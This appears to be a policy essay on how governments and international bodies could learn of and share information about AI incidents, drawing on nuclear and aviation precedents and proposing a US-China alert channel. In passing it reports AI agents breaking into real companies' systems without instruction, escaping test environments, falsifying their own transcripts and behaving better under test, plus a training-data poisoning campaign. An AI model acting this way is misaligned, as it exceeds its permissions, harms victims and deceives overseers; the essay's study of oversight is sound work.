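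Some governments use older reporting systems, such as India's guidelines on cyber incidents, which set a six-hour deadline. These systems usually keep their original criteria for what must be reported, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data and interrupts no service may not require a report to anyone. The study may understate how prepared these countries are, because it excluded defence rules and duties to report only near misses. It also could not count general laws on hacking or data breaches that never mention AI, some of which would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

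The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, assessing 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, who leads an AI safety institute there, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University directed the project, and people from Chinese institutions wrote the report.

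Since the assessment used public information, it would miss an unannounced confidential channel, and a country could score well for a good written procedure it had never used. Companies that such rules would affect, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, also contributed to the report. Still, two teams with different backers and methods both found that most governments have barely begun.

### Confidential reporting or public disclosure?

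These laws mostly produce confidential reporting, though they require some public disclosure before anything goes wrong. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A framework describes how a company plans to handle an incident, but the public still has no right to know that one has happened.

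California's legislature justified secrecy in the statute itself, saying that publishing incident reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. An attacker could learn from a description of an unrepaired weakness. Companies may also report more fully when plaintiffs and competitors can't read the reports. The European code of practice is meant to encourage fuller reporting by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that assurance might not help much if the report were public. Early reports are also often wrong. Anthropic had to withdraw some of what it said in July about its models' beliefs, and a company that feared similar embarrassment might tell a regulator less.

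One reason to publish failure reports is that other developers may have the same weakness. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made a public announcement. SB 53 lets California officials share a report with several parts of government but not with a rival developer, so a confidential report from OpenAI might not have led to that search. Schwab and colleagues also found no body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied that was responsible for comparing developers' reports and noticing failures that several models shared.

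Publication also lets outsiders check whether officials act on the reports they receive. Japan's nuclear regulator kept a warning about TEPCO's reactors from the public for two years and achieved very little with it. California's emergency office can receive incident reports under SB 53, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not authorise the office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while government checks their claims. But a regulator can't check much if it has only a few sentences about an incident and no power to ask for more.

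The arguments for secrecy are strongest in the first days, while a weakness is still unfixed and nobody is sure what happened. They are much weaker a year later, but SB 53 sets no date after which a report becomes public. In the yearly summary, officials may publish little more than a count of incidents, because there are so few frontier developers that any detail could identify the company. If officials apply the threshold as they did in 2026, they could leave the breach of Hugging Face out of that count.

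## Which AI warning shots would other countries miss?

Foreign governments would be most likely to miss AI failures that stay inside a developer's own computers or inside a military or security system. A failing AI system seldom leaves a physical trace in another country, whereas fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant without any disclosure from the Soviet government. To learn of an AI failure, outsiders usually depend on a victim who is free to speak, a product they can test, or an insider who has somewhere to report it.

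The table scores five kinds of failure on these four routes. A score of 2 means outsiders can usually use the route, 1 means they sometimes can, and 0 means they hardly ever can. The first number in each pair applies if the developer or operator is in an open society, with a free press and independent courts, and the second applies if it is in a closed one. An asterisk marks a judgement with no documented AI case behind it.

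| Type of failure | Trace abroad | Victim free to speak | Outsiders can test | Insider with somewhere to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users of a public product | 2 / 1* | 2 / 1* | 2 / 1* | 1* / 0* |
| Intrusion into another company's systems | 1 / 1* | 1 / 1* | 1 / 1 | 1* / 0* |
| Misbehaviour in internal use | 0* / 0* | 0* / 0* | 1 / 0* | 1 / 0* |
| Failure in a military or security system | 1* / 1* | 0* / 0* | 0* / 0* | 1* / 0* |
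| Failure of a downloaded open-weight model run by someone else | 1* / 1* | 1* / 1* | 2 / 2 | 0* / 0* |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one good route can be enough for other countries to learn of a failure. Only two of the scores for closed societies are based on evidence, and both come from tests of Chinese open-weight models.

Faults in a public product are the easiest to notice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which any user could see. Censors in a closed society could delete complaints about a similar fault, but not those written by foreign users.

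Whether other countries learn of an intrusion depends more on where the victim is than on where the developer is. A German company could speak as freely about a Chinese agent as an American one, if it noticed the break-in and could tell whose agent it was. Testers sometimes catch agents hacking too. On 4 August 2026, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported new cases from two independent testers, one of them Britain's AI Security Institute.

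When an AI system misbehaves in a company's internal use, there is no outside victim, so an insider may be the only source. In 2026, for example, unnamed sources told Reuters, in a story carried by Calcalist, that OpenAI was investigating further containment failures. One source said that the failures were limited and that no agent was thought to have left the company's network. A foreign government probably could not have learned of these cases if nobody had talked.

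A military AI failure may well kill people abroad, but the survivors can't tell whether an officer or an AI system chose the target. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, points out that nobody without access to classified information can know how much armies already use AI.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model thoroughly and still miss what somebody does with it. The same essay considers a pandemic that a criminal started with AI's help. Everyone would notice the pandemic, but perhaps nobody would learn that AI had played a part. If the criminal used a company's hosted model, the company might have deleted the conversations or prefer to conceal them, and the criminal could have split the work between several accounts. If the criminal used a downloaded model, its developer would have no record of the conversations.

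### What silence shows

Suppose a country has published no AI incidents of some kind. The right conclusion depends on how many such incidents would have become public. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that one happened anyway:

*P(incident | silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]*

where *p* is the chance of an incident before considering the silence, and *s* is the share of incidents that surface. The formula assumes that nobody reports an incident that did not happen.

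Suppose that 50 out of 100 countries have each had an incident. If 80 percent of incidents become public, 40 countries report one and 60 stay silent. Of those 60, 10 are hiding an incident, so the chance that a silent country had one is about 17 percent. If only 20 percent become public, 40 of the 90 silent countries are hiding an incident, and the chance is 44 percent, only slightly below the 50 percent we would estimate without knowing which countries were silent.

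The starting estimate also matters. An observer who was 90 percent sure that a country's developers had suffered an incident should still be 64 percent sure after silence in the more open case, and 88 percent sure in the more closed one.

A lack of reports is also weak evidence that nothing happened until incidents have had time to become public. Google's case took about four months to become public in 2026, and one of Anthropic's took eight. If 80 percent of an open country's incidents eventually become public but only 20 percent do so within a month, a month without reports from that country is no stronger evidence than a permanent lack of reports from a closed country where only 20 percent ever do.

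Counting published incidents is therefore a bad way to compare countries. A country with 10 incidents that publishes 80 percent of them has 8 on record, while one with 30 incidents that publishes 20 percent has 6 and looks safer. Dividing each count by the share of incidents published would fix this, but nobody has measured that share for AI. Six published incidents could mean there were 15 in total if 40 percent are published, or 60 if only 10 percent are.

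The share also differs between kinds of failure within a country. The United States may be close to the 80 percent case for a chatbot that insults its users, and much closer to the 20 percent case for an agent that misbehaves inside a laboratory. A fairer comparison would use evidence that neither government controls, such as break-ins discovered by victims in third countries or results from running the same test on both countries' models.

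### Why incident databases inherit the bias

Public databases of AI incidents mostly record what somebody has already published. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scans reputable news media. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, which it encourages with a leaderboard.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) consists of an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the monitor classed the event as an incident or a hazard. Entry 1633 in the AI Incident Database links four reports, including one from Reuters and the British institute's account of its tests. Neither database could have listed these events while they were recorded only in internal log files.

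A censored press therefore almost certainly leads to fewer entries, whatever the real number of failures. Sidhu and colleagues do not measure this bias by country, so its size is unknown.

Counting rules also distort comparisons between countries. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The British institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the tests behind entry 1633. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents at frontier laboratories. An open country whose companies publish detailed counts could look thousands of times worse than one whose companies publish a single vague statement.

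The databases also contain little information about causes. Ezell and colleagues note that the databases rely on voluntary or public information, which usually leaves out an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. A foreign developer may learn from an entry that an agent broke into a server, but not learn enough to check whether its own agents would do the same.

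### Warnings that people saw and ignored

Better disclosure would not have helped with several of the warnings that came before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, because they were already public. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists them:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful hacking operations. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
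- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Security companies published the details.
- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions. The account was deep inside a 244-page document.
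- On 1 July, the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attacker that appeared to be automated from end to end.

Digital Spirits suggests that presentation made much of the difference. In July the companies themselves stressed that the events mattered, whereas less well-known security firms reported the Mexican case. This is plausible, but the events themselves also differed. People directed the Chinese and Mexican attacks, and the Mythos escape hurt nobody, whereas agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, though nobody had told them to attack it.

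The incident shocked politicians but surprised developers less. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls it an open secret that people in the industry had long expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent it.

People can also notice a warning and draw the wrong lesson. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI described the breach as proof of its models' extraordinary power, although it mainly revealed lowered safeguards and a badly built test environment. She worries that this account steers lawmakers toward "kill switches" for overly powerful machines. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. But the bill would also require them to report safety incidents, one of the remedies Klonick recommends.

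### Do warning shots change policy?

*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a question posted online early in the COVID-19 pandemic, counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The questioner thought such an event unlikely because an AI would have to be capable enough to frighten people but weak enough to fail at taking over, and a system in that narrow range would probably wait until it was stronger.

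One reply argued that the standard was too high. It expected many smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI assistants threatening their users, which would persuade most people that there was a serious problem. It also described a more worrying possibility, in which developers gradually eliminate the visible failures and only those involving patient deception remain. Whether anyone heeded the warning would then depend on how far they were willing to generalise.

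Gwern objects to the whole idea of a warning shot in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, arguing that it is a conclusion rather than an observation because, by definition, nothing terrible happened. People can disagree about whether an incident was a warning or just a bug that is easy to patch. His example is "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened users and became the subject of songs and jokes. Industrial accidents often follow the same course, after many small faults that did no harm at the time and so led everyone to relax.

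*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues against the hope that small disasters will bring easy support for safety rules. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "maybe" and adds that people must prepare now if they want to use one.

In 2026, governments responded to announced capabilities as well as accidents. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the Trump administration's hands-off approach began to change in April, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. By June, before the breach of Hugging Face, the president had ordered a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and the government had briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. After the breach, Dempsey reports, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and California's attorney general issued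 a subpoena on 30 September. Dempsey also warns that much of the activity may be "churn".

This record counts against the strong form of Gwern's view, because an event that injured nobody led to investigations and bills within weeks. It does not settle whether the response was adequate, which the writers judge by very different standards. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts a response as adequate only if most policy-makers want to stop AI development. The 2026 response failed that standard, as would the response to almost any event.

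*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out eight conditions an event must meet to work as a warning shot, and concludes that perhaps no event will ever meet them all. The event must, for example, be sudden, surprise its audience and turn people against further AI development. A technically serious event can still fail as a warning. A 2015 cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians but made little lasting impression outside the security world, while the 2021 attack on an American fuel pipeline damaged nothing physical but caused queues at petrol stations and a political crisis. The main risk, according to the essay, is that people will respond to AI attacks by buying more AI for defence. This happened to some extent in July, when the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open AI security tools, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*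 describes.

*Warning shots*, a post written after the Hugging Face breach, is more hopeful. It argues that governments don't need a catastrophe to act, because politicians who understand that AI could kill them too will treat it like a threat of war. Its best example is nuclear weapons, whose importance governments grasped before seeing one explode. A commenter disagreed, saying that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only after something vivid, though a realistic fictional scenario might be enough.

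Reaching an international agreement is harder still. The Option Space, a newsletter, compares the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania with Chernobyl. Three Mile Island alarmed many governments but produced no treaty, because the harm stayed within the United States. Chernobyl led to two conventions within five months because its fallout crossed borders, the cause was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to draft the texts. The breach of Hugging Face had a clear cause, but it did little harm across borders, and AI has no agency of comparable standing.

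### What a government can find out alone

A government that expects no help from abroad can still test other countries' released models, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. It cannot test the newer models that foreign companies use internally. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Other countries may not benefit from the results. The White House has declined to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*, so even allies may not know what the framework measures.

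A government that traces attacks on its own networks gets evidence that no foreign censor can remove. Investigators can now work quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI model helped its staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days and separate real damage from decoys. But *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the company went to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. An attacker's speed may reveal that it is an AI without identifying the developer, whose own logs are usually the best evidence. A government could improve its chances of identifying the developer by asking victims to preserve their records and comparing them, since several attacks may share servers or file names. It would still learn nothing about agents that stayed on networks in their own country.

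Technical papers are easy to collect, and governments probably read too few of them. Anyone who read far enough could have found the Mythos escape in April. Missing papers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. He could infer this because they had published freely before. Foreign readers would see no such change at a company that has never published its failures.

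Insiders can reveal what happens in internal use, and a foreign government could offer them a secure way to make contact, legal help or asylum. But it could not protect them from prosecution before they left, or their relatives who stayed behind. A government that treats every contact with foreigners as spying could also use the offer to justify watching safety researchers more closely. Informants also make mistakes. The Soviet visitors to Brussels dated the Kyshtym explosion several months too late.

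Of these options, only intelligence agencies might learn of failures in a foreign military system without an insider's willing help. They can intercept messages or break into a developer's network, but the developer may reasonably take this for an attempt to steal its models. The findings may also be hard to interpret. The CIA heard early rumours about Kyshtym but still misunderstood the cause two decades later. An agency that discovered an AI failure might also keep it secret to protect its sources. Its government might then know about the danger while every other country, including its allies, continued to assume that nothing had gone wrong.

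## How should countries share information about AI incidents?

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China said that they would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, although the White House called AI "SI", for super intelligence, the name President Trump prefers. Neither statement defines an incident. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

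Governments have built systems for sharing information about other dangers, such as nuclear accidents, plane crashes and pilots' near misses. Each has had to allow for countries that would rather not disclose anything, and they do this in quite different ways.

### Nuclear accidents: a duty to warn

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after Chernobyl. A country must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It must tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and where, and then add what it knows about the cause and the release. It must also answer their questions promptly and keep a contact point open around the clock.

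The country that had the accident decides whether the accident meets these conditions. Nobody can inspect the site to check, or fine a government that stays silent. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although governments may report them voluntarily.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a possible source, and none reported one. A team led by the French scientist Olivier Masson analysed more than a thousand measurements and concluded in 2019 that the ruthenium had probably come from the Mayak nuclear plant in Russia. Russia denied it. Even if Masson's team was right, Russia may not have broken the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, because the amounts that reached other countries were harmless.

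The convention therefore helps most with governments that are willing to report but might be slow, since their officials know in advance whom to call and what to say. When a government was unwilling to report an accident, other countries could still detect it with air filters. An AI treaty modelled on this convention would not have an equivalent way to detect unreported incidents.

### Plane crashes: shared evidence

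The international rules for investigating plane crashes, in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, give several countries access to the evidence. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and help read the flight recorders. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The lead country should publish a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary.

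On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation, and the United States took part because Boeing is American. American specialists helped extract data from the flight recorders. That May, The Wall Street Journal reported American officials' early assessment that somebody in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into the dive. Chinese investigators published short statements on the first two anniversaries, but more than four years after the crash they have not published a final report. In 2025 China's aviation regulator reportedly refused a request for the findings, saying that releasing them could endanger national security and social stability.

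Annex 13 could not force China to publish a report. It also forbids visiting representatives from revealing findings without the lead country's consent, so the public learned of the American assessment only through a leak. Even without a report, airlines benefited because a second government had seen the recorder data and could judge whether thousands of other 737s were at risk.

### Near misses that pilots report

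On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA instead, which has no power to punish them. NASA staff remove identifying details, warn the industry about hazards and put the anonymous accounts in a public database. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received about two million reports.

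Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often near misses happen. The system also operates inside one country, so it does nothing about governments that are unwilling to share information. But other countries, including China, have set up confidential reporting for aviation staff, so the method can work under very different political systems.

### One reporting system or several?

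In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices, which the table applies to the pilots' system.

| Choice | Options | US pilots' system |
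|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Pilots and other aviation staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger got | A flaw, exposure to the flaw, a near miss or harm | Mostly flaws and near misses |
| Duty to report | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
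| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Warnings and a public database |

The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report their mistakes voluntarily to an office that may fine them. They suggest that AI may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another in which citizens' reports can lead to an audit.

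Countries can keep their own rules about who must report AI incidents and still describe those incidents in the same way. In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework of 29 criteria for doing so, most of them optional. They include the date, a description of the incident, the severity and type of harm, the people affected, the industry, the data, the model and its task. With comparable reports, an official in Japan could more easily see that a failure in Canada resembled one at home. But the framework does not require anyone to file a report or set a threshold for warning another country.

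### Which incidents should other countries hear about?

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a threshold. Officials would work through eight criteria and then choose one of three options: "escalate", which calls for an international response; "alert", which passes on information or offers help; or "discard". They would escalate immediately if an AI system has given expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or a developer cannot confirm that it can stop its system. The International Health Regulations similarly list a few diseases that countries must always report.

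The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened three months after the proposal came out, so it makes a fair test.

| Question | Answer for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes |
| 2. Is this kind of system in scope? | Yes |
| 3. Is there weapons help, theft of weights or loss of control? | Arguable: OpenAI could stop its tests but did not know that its agents had broken in |
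| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, but most of the evidence was still in company files |
| 5. Was the harm severe or catastrophic? | Probably not |
| 6. Does stopping its spread take international action? | Probably not, because the attack had ended |
| 7. Did permanent harm have consequences abroad? | None known |
| 8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe, and could it happen elsewhere? | It could happen elsewhere; how bad it might have been is a matter of judgement |

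The breach could get any of the three results, depending on who answered the questions. An official who thought that OpenAI had lost control would escalate at question 3. One who disagreed would reach question 8, and would issue an alert only if the breach could easily have become severe. Otherwise the official would discard it, even though agents built on Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models also broke into real systems that year. Discarding such a near miss seems wrong, because other developers most need the warning when they share the weakness, even if the damage so far is modest.

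Question 4 could have given a clearer answer. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that show the same behaviour in different models within about 90 days, and judge their combined harm. The Google and RubyGems cases from May would probably have belonged in the same group, but in mid-July the public did not know that AI agents were behind either. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that only a central body with reports from several developers could make such a comparison.

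They tried the criteria on ten earlier incidents, which resulted in five escalations, two alerts and three cases with no action. Those three included Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets, which they thought might otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. This is inconsistent with the proposal's second criterion, which excludes no domains, because they treated military use as out of scope. They suggest that officials could at least refer such cases elsewhere.

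Whether an AI incident must be reported can depend on when it happens as well as how severe it is. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting a legal duty, modelled partly on the rules for nuclear power and aviation, but only after a model's release. That limit would have excluded much of the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, where an unreleased model did most of the damage.

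### Should reporting near misses be compulsory?

GovAI wants compulsory reporting to include near misses. Its September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

1. Add near misses to compulsory reporting.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to trace AI agents to their developers more reliably.
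5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Under the first two, OpenAI would probably have had to report on 5 July, when its staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. That was six days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

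The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposes broad legal reporting duties. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) accepts that near misses can matter for safety, but calls voluntary channels "generally better suited to surfacing and analyzing them". The Forum argues that broad duties would give officials too many reports and make the serious ones harder to spot. It adds that companies could become less willing to share information voluntarily if telling a rival about a near miss meant they had to report it to a regulator.

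The number of reports would depend on the definition of an incident. Anthropic's first review, which looked for break-ins, found six test runs to report. At the rate found by Britain's AI Security Institute, which also counted fairly minor actions, it would have had about 11,600, more than any regulator could investigate.

But when the 2026 break-ins began, the Frontier Model Forum's members already had a voluntary agreement, made in March 2025, to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, including models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all members, yet Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. The companies may have exchanged warnings privately. In November 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) noted that it was unclear how members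 used the agreement. Six months later the Forum said the agreement had led to concrete safety improvements, but didn't describe them. On the public evidence, the agreement did little in the kind of case it seems designed for.

Aviation uses both methods. Except for the smallest aircraft, countries must investigate any "serious incident", meaning one in which an accident was highly likely, such as a near collision. Staff can report lesser mistakes voluntarily. An AI rule could likewise require a report when an agent, without permission, takes over a system or gets out of a test environment, and leave other near misses to a confidential channel. That would meet much of the Forum's objection about numbers, but it would not satisfy companies that oppose any compulsory reporting of failures that hurt nobody.

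### Who may report, and who investigates?

A reporting system misses fewer failures when more kinds of people can report to it. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 percent of aircraft collisions with birds or other wildlife were reported to the FAA. One main system received most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent, and added details to another 7 percent that others had already reported. An equivalent system for AI would accept reports from contractors, victims and volunteers as well as developers. The contractor Irregular, for example, might have been able to report break-ins by several developers' models in 2026.

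Some AI failures may leave nothing for a developer to report. The Pravda network, which Gomez and colleagues link to Russian military intelligence, put propaganda on more than 280 websites so that AI companies would collect it as training data. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. Gomez and colleagues say that intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the campaign, which produced no signal in any developer's systems. An international AI body would therefore need permission to act on unofficial sources, as the World Health Organization can with outbreaks.

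An investigation on the aviation model would let the victim's country take part. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into a German company, China would lead the investigation and Germany could send a representative to read the laboratory's logs. But an AI developer's logs may contain its most valuable methods, whereas flight recorders reveal little about how to build an aircraft. China would be reluctant to show the logs to Germany, and China and the United States are unlikely to show theirs to each other. Countries would more readily accept written questions, or experts from a third country that both sides trust, but they could also obstruct these more easily.

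The logs are less reliable than flight recorders, which an airline can't easily rewrite after a crash. A developer controls its own logs, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts. GovAI's recommendations on preserving data and tracing agents would therefore help foreign investigators too. Without these measures, a government could truthfully tell those investigators that it had found nothing, because nobody had kept the evidence.

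### Confidential reports or public ones?

Confidentiality probably brings in more reports, but other developers learn only what officials pass on. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year, and companies would report 80 of them confidentially but only 40 publicly. If officials pass on the lessons of a third of the confidential reports, other developers learn from about 27 failures, compared with 40 under the public system. They would learn from more failures under the confidential system only if officials passed on the lessons of more than half the reports. Nobody has measured these shares for AI, and companies may be more willing to hide failures than the example assumes.

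Public reports also let outsiders check whether the company's account is true and whether officials acted on it. In the TEPCO case, Japan's regulator was slow to act.

The pilots' system gets some of both benefits by publishing accounts without names. This is harder in AI because there are so few leading developers. Delaying publication is more promising. A developer could warn officials and exposed competitors within days, and publish a fuller account once it had repaired the weakness, or after a year at the latest. Aviation has a similar timetable, though the China Eastern case shows that a government may ignore it.

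Companies would also need a reason to take part. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from legal liability for what developers disclose. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests something like a bond, in which each developer pays money in advance and gets it back in stages as long as it participates in good faith. This would give developers a financial reason to keep reporting, but the scheme could withhold money over a hidden incident only if someone discovered it. A safe harbour could also prevent victims from using a company's own admission against it. The pilots' system limits this problem by refusing protection for accidents and crimes, and an AI version could similarly exclude incidents that had already hurt people.

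### What could the United States and China accept?

Both countries have accepted duties to notify others of nuclear accidents and to investigate plane crashes, although both opted out of the nuclear convention's binding procedures for settling disputes. Neither is likely to accept inspectors or fines for AI.

The American government seems more comfortable with warnings than with new limits on developers. When the two leaders agreed on the alert channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing models before release. The United States, which has left the World Health Organization, may also prefer a direct line to Beijing over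 a new international agency.

Chinese institutions have discussed more ambitious arrangements. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries each set up specialist contact points, share information about near misses, meet deadlines for responding and use common reporting fields based partly on the OECD's work. It says it does not represent any country's position, and it does not specify which information should be confidential and which public. In its survey, only seven of the 24 countries assessed had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information across borders and holding joint exercises.

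China's main worry about reporting an incident would probably be American sanctions. The United States could promise not to use a prompt report as grounds for export controls, though China might doubt that a later administration or Congress would keep the promise. Offers of help might be more believable. A second convention from 1986 lets countries ask for assistance after a nuclear accident, and an AI agreement could offer technical details of a fix or specialists to help remove an agent from a network. African countries reported more meningitis after reporting brought them vaccine, but nobody has tested whether such rewards would work for AI.

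American officials have the opposite worry, that a detailed report would show a rival how to exploit a weakness. An alert could describe the danger and the protective steps without explaining the attack. Military systems would be even harder to include. At the September summit, the two countries put military contacts on a separate track and agreed to speed up work on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

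*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is a short plan that tries to meet both countries' concerns. Each government would report within 48 hours if an AI incident killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. The 48-hour limit is sensible, but the triggers are not well chosen. A single deepfake fraud can cost far more than $200,000 and so would count, while an agent that escaped from its laboratory and did no damage would not. Developers from both countries would also review the reports, so competitors would see one another's failures.

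### The least that would still be useful

A smaller agreement would need three things, the first of which is a contact point in each country with technical staff on duty at all hours. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and its title calls for practice before an emergency. A line is of little use if nobody answers it, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Monthly test messages would at least show that the channel works on an ordinary day.

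The agreement would also need a short list of triggers. Gomez and colleagues' immediate triggers are a good start: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights of a dangerous model, and a system that its developer cannot confirm it can stop. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to add unauthorised entry by an AI agent into computers in another country, even if it causes no damage. That trigger would have covered the June breach of an Australian government health portal and the takeover of a German wiki, both by OpenAI's agents. It would be fairly easy to apply, because officials would not have to estimate how much harm could have resulted.

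Finally, each government should be able to ask the other to verify a suspected incident and get a first answer within, say, 24 hours. The request could be based on a victim's logs, a newspaper story or a researcher's findings. This matters most with an unwilling government, which could no longer keep quiet simply by not raising the incident first. It could still lie, but a false answer on record would be embarrassing if a victim's evidence later contradicted it, and the other government would learn something from a refusal to answer.

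None of this would have helped much in early July 2026, because the American government could not have passed on what OpenAI had not told it. China already requires companies to report some incidents to the state, but the United States has no general federal reporting requirement for AI developers, and California's reporting threshold did not cover the Hugging Face breach. A hotline could leave the American government with less to share than the Chinese government, even though American companies disclosed far more to the public. To meet its obligations under the agreement, the American government would have to require developers to report to it any incident that meets the same few triggers.
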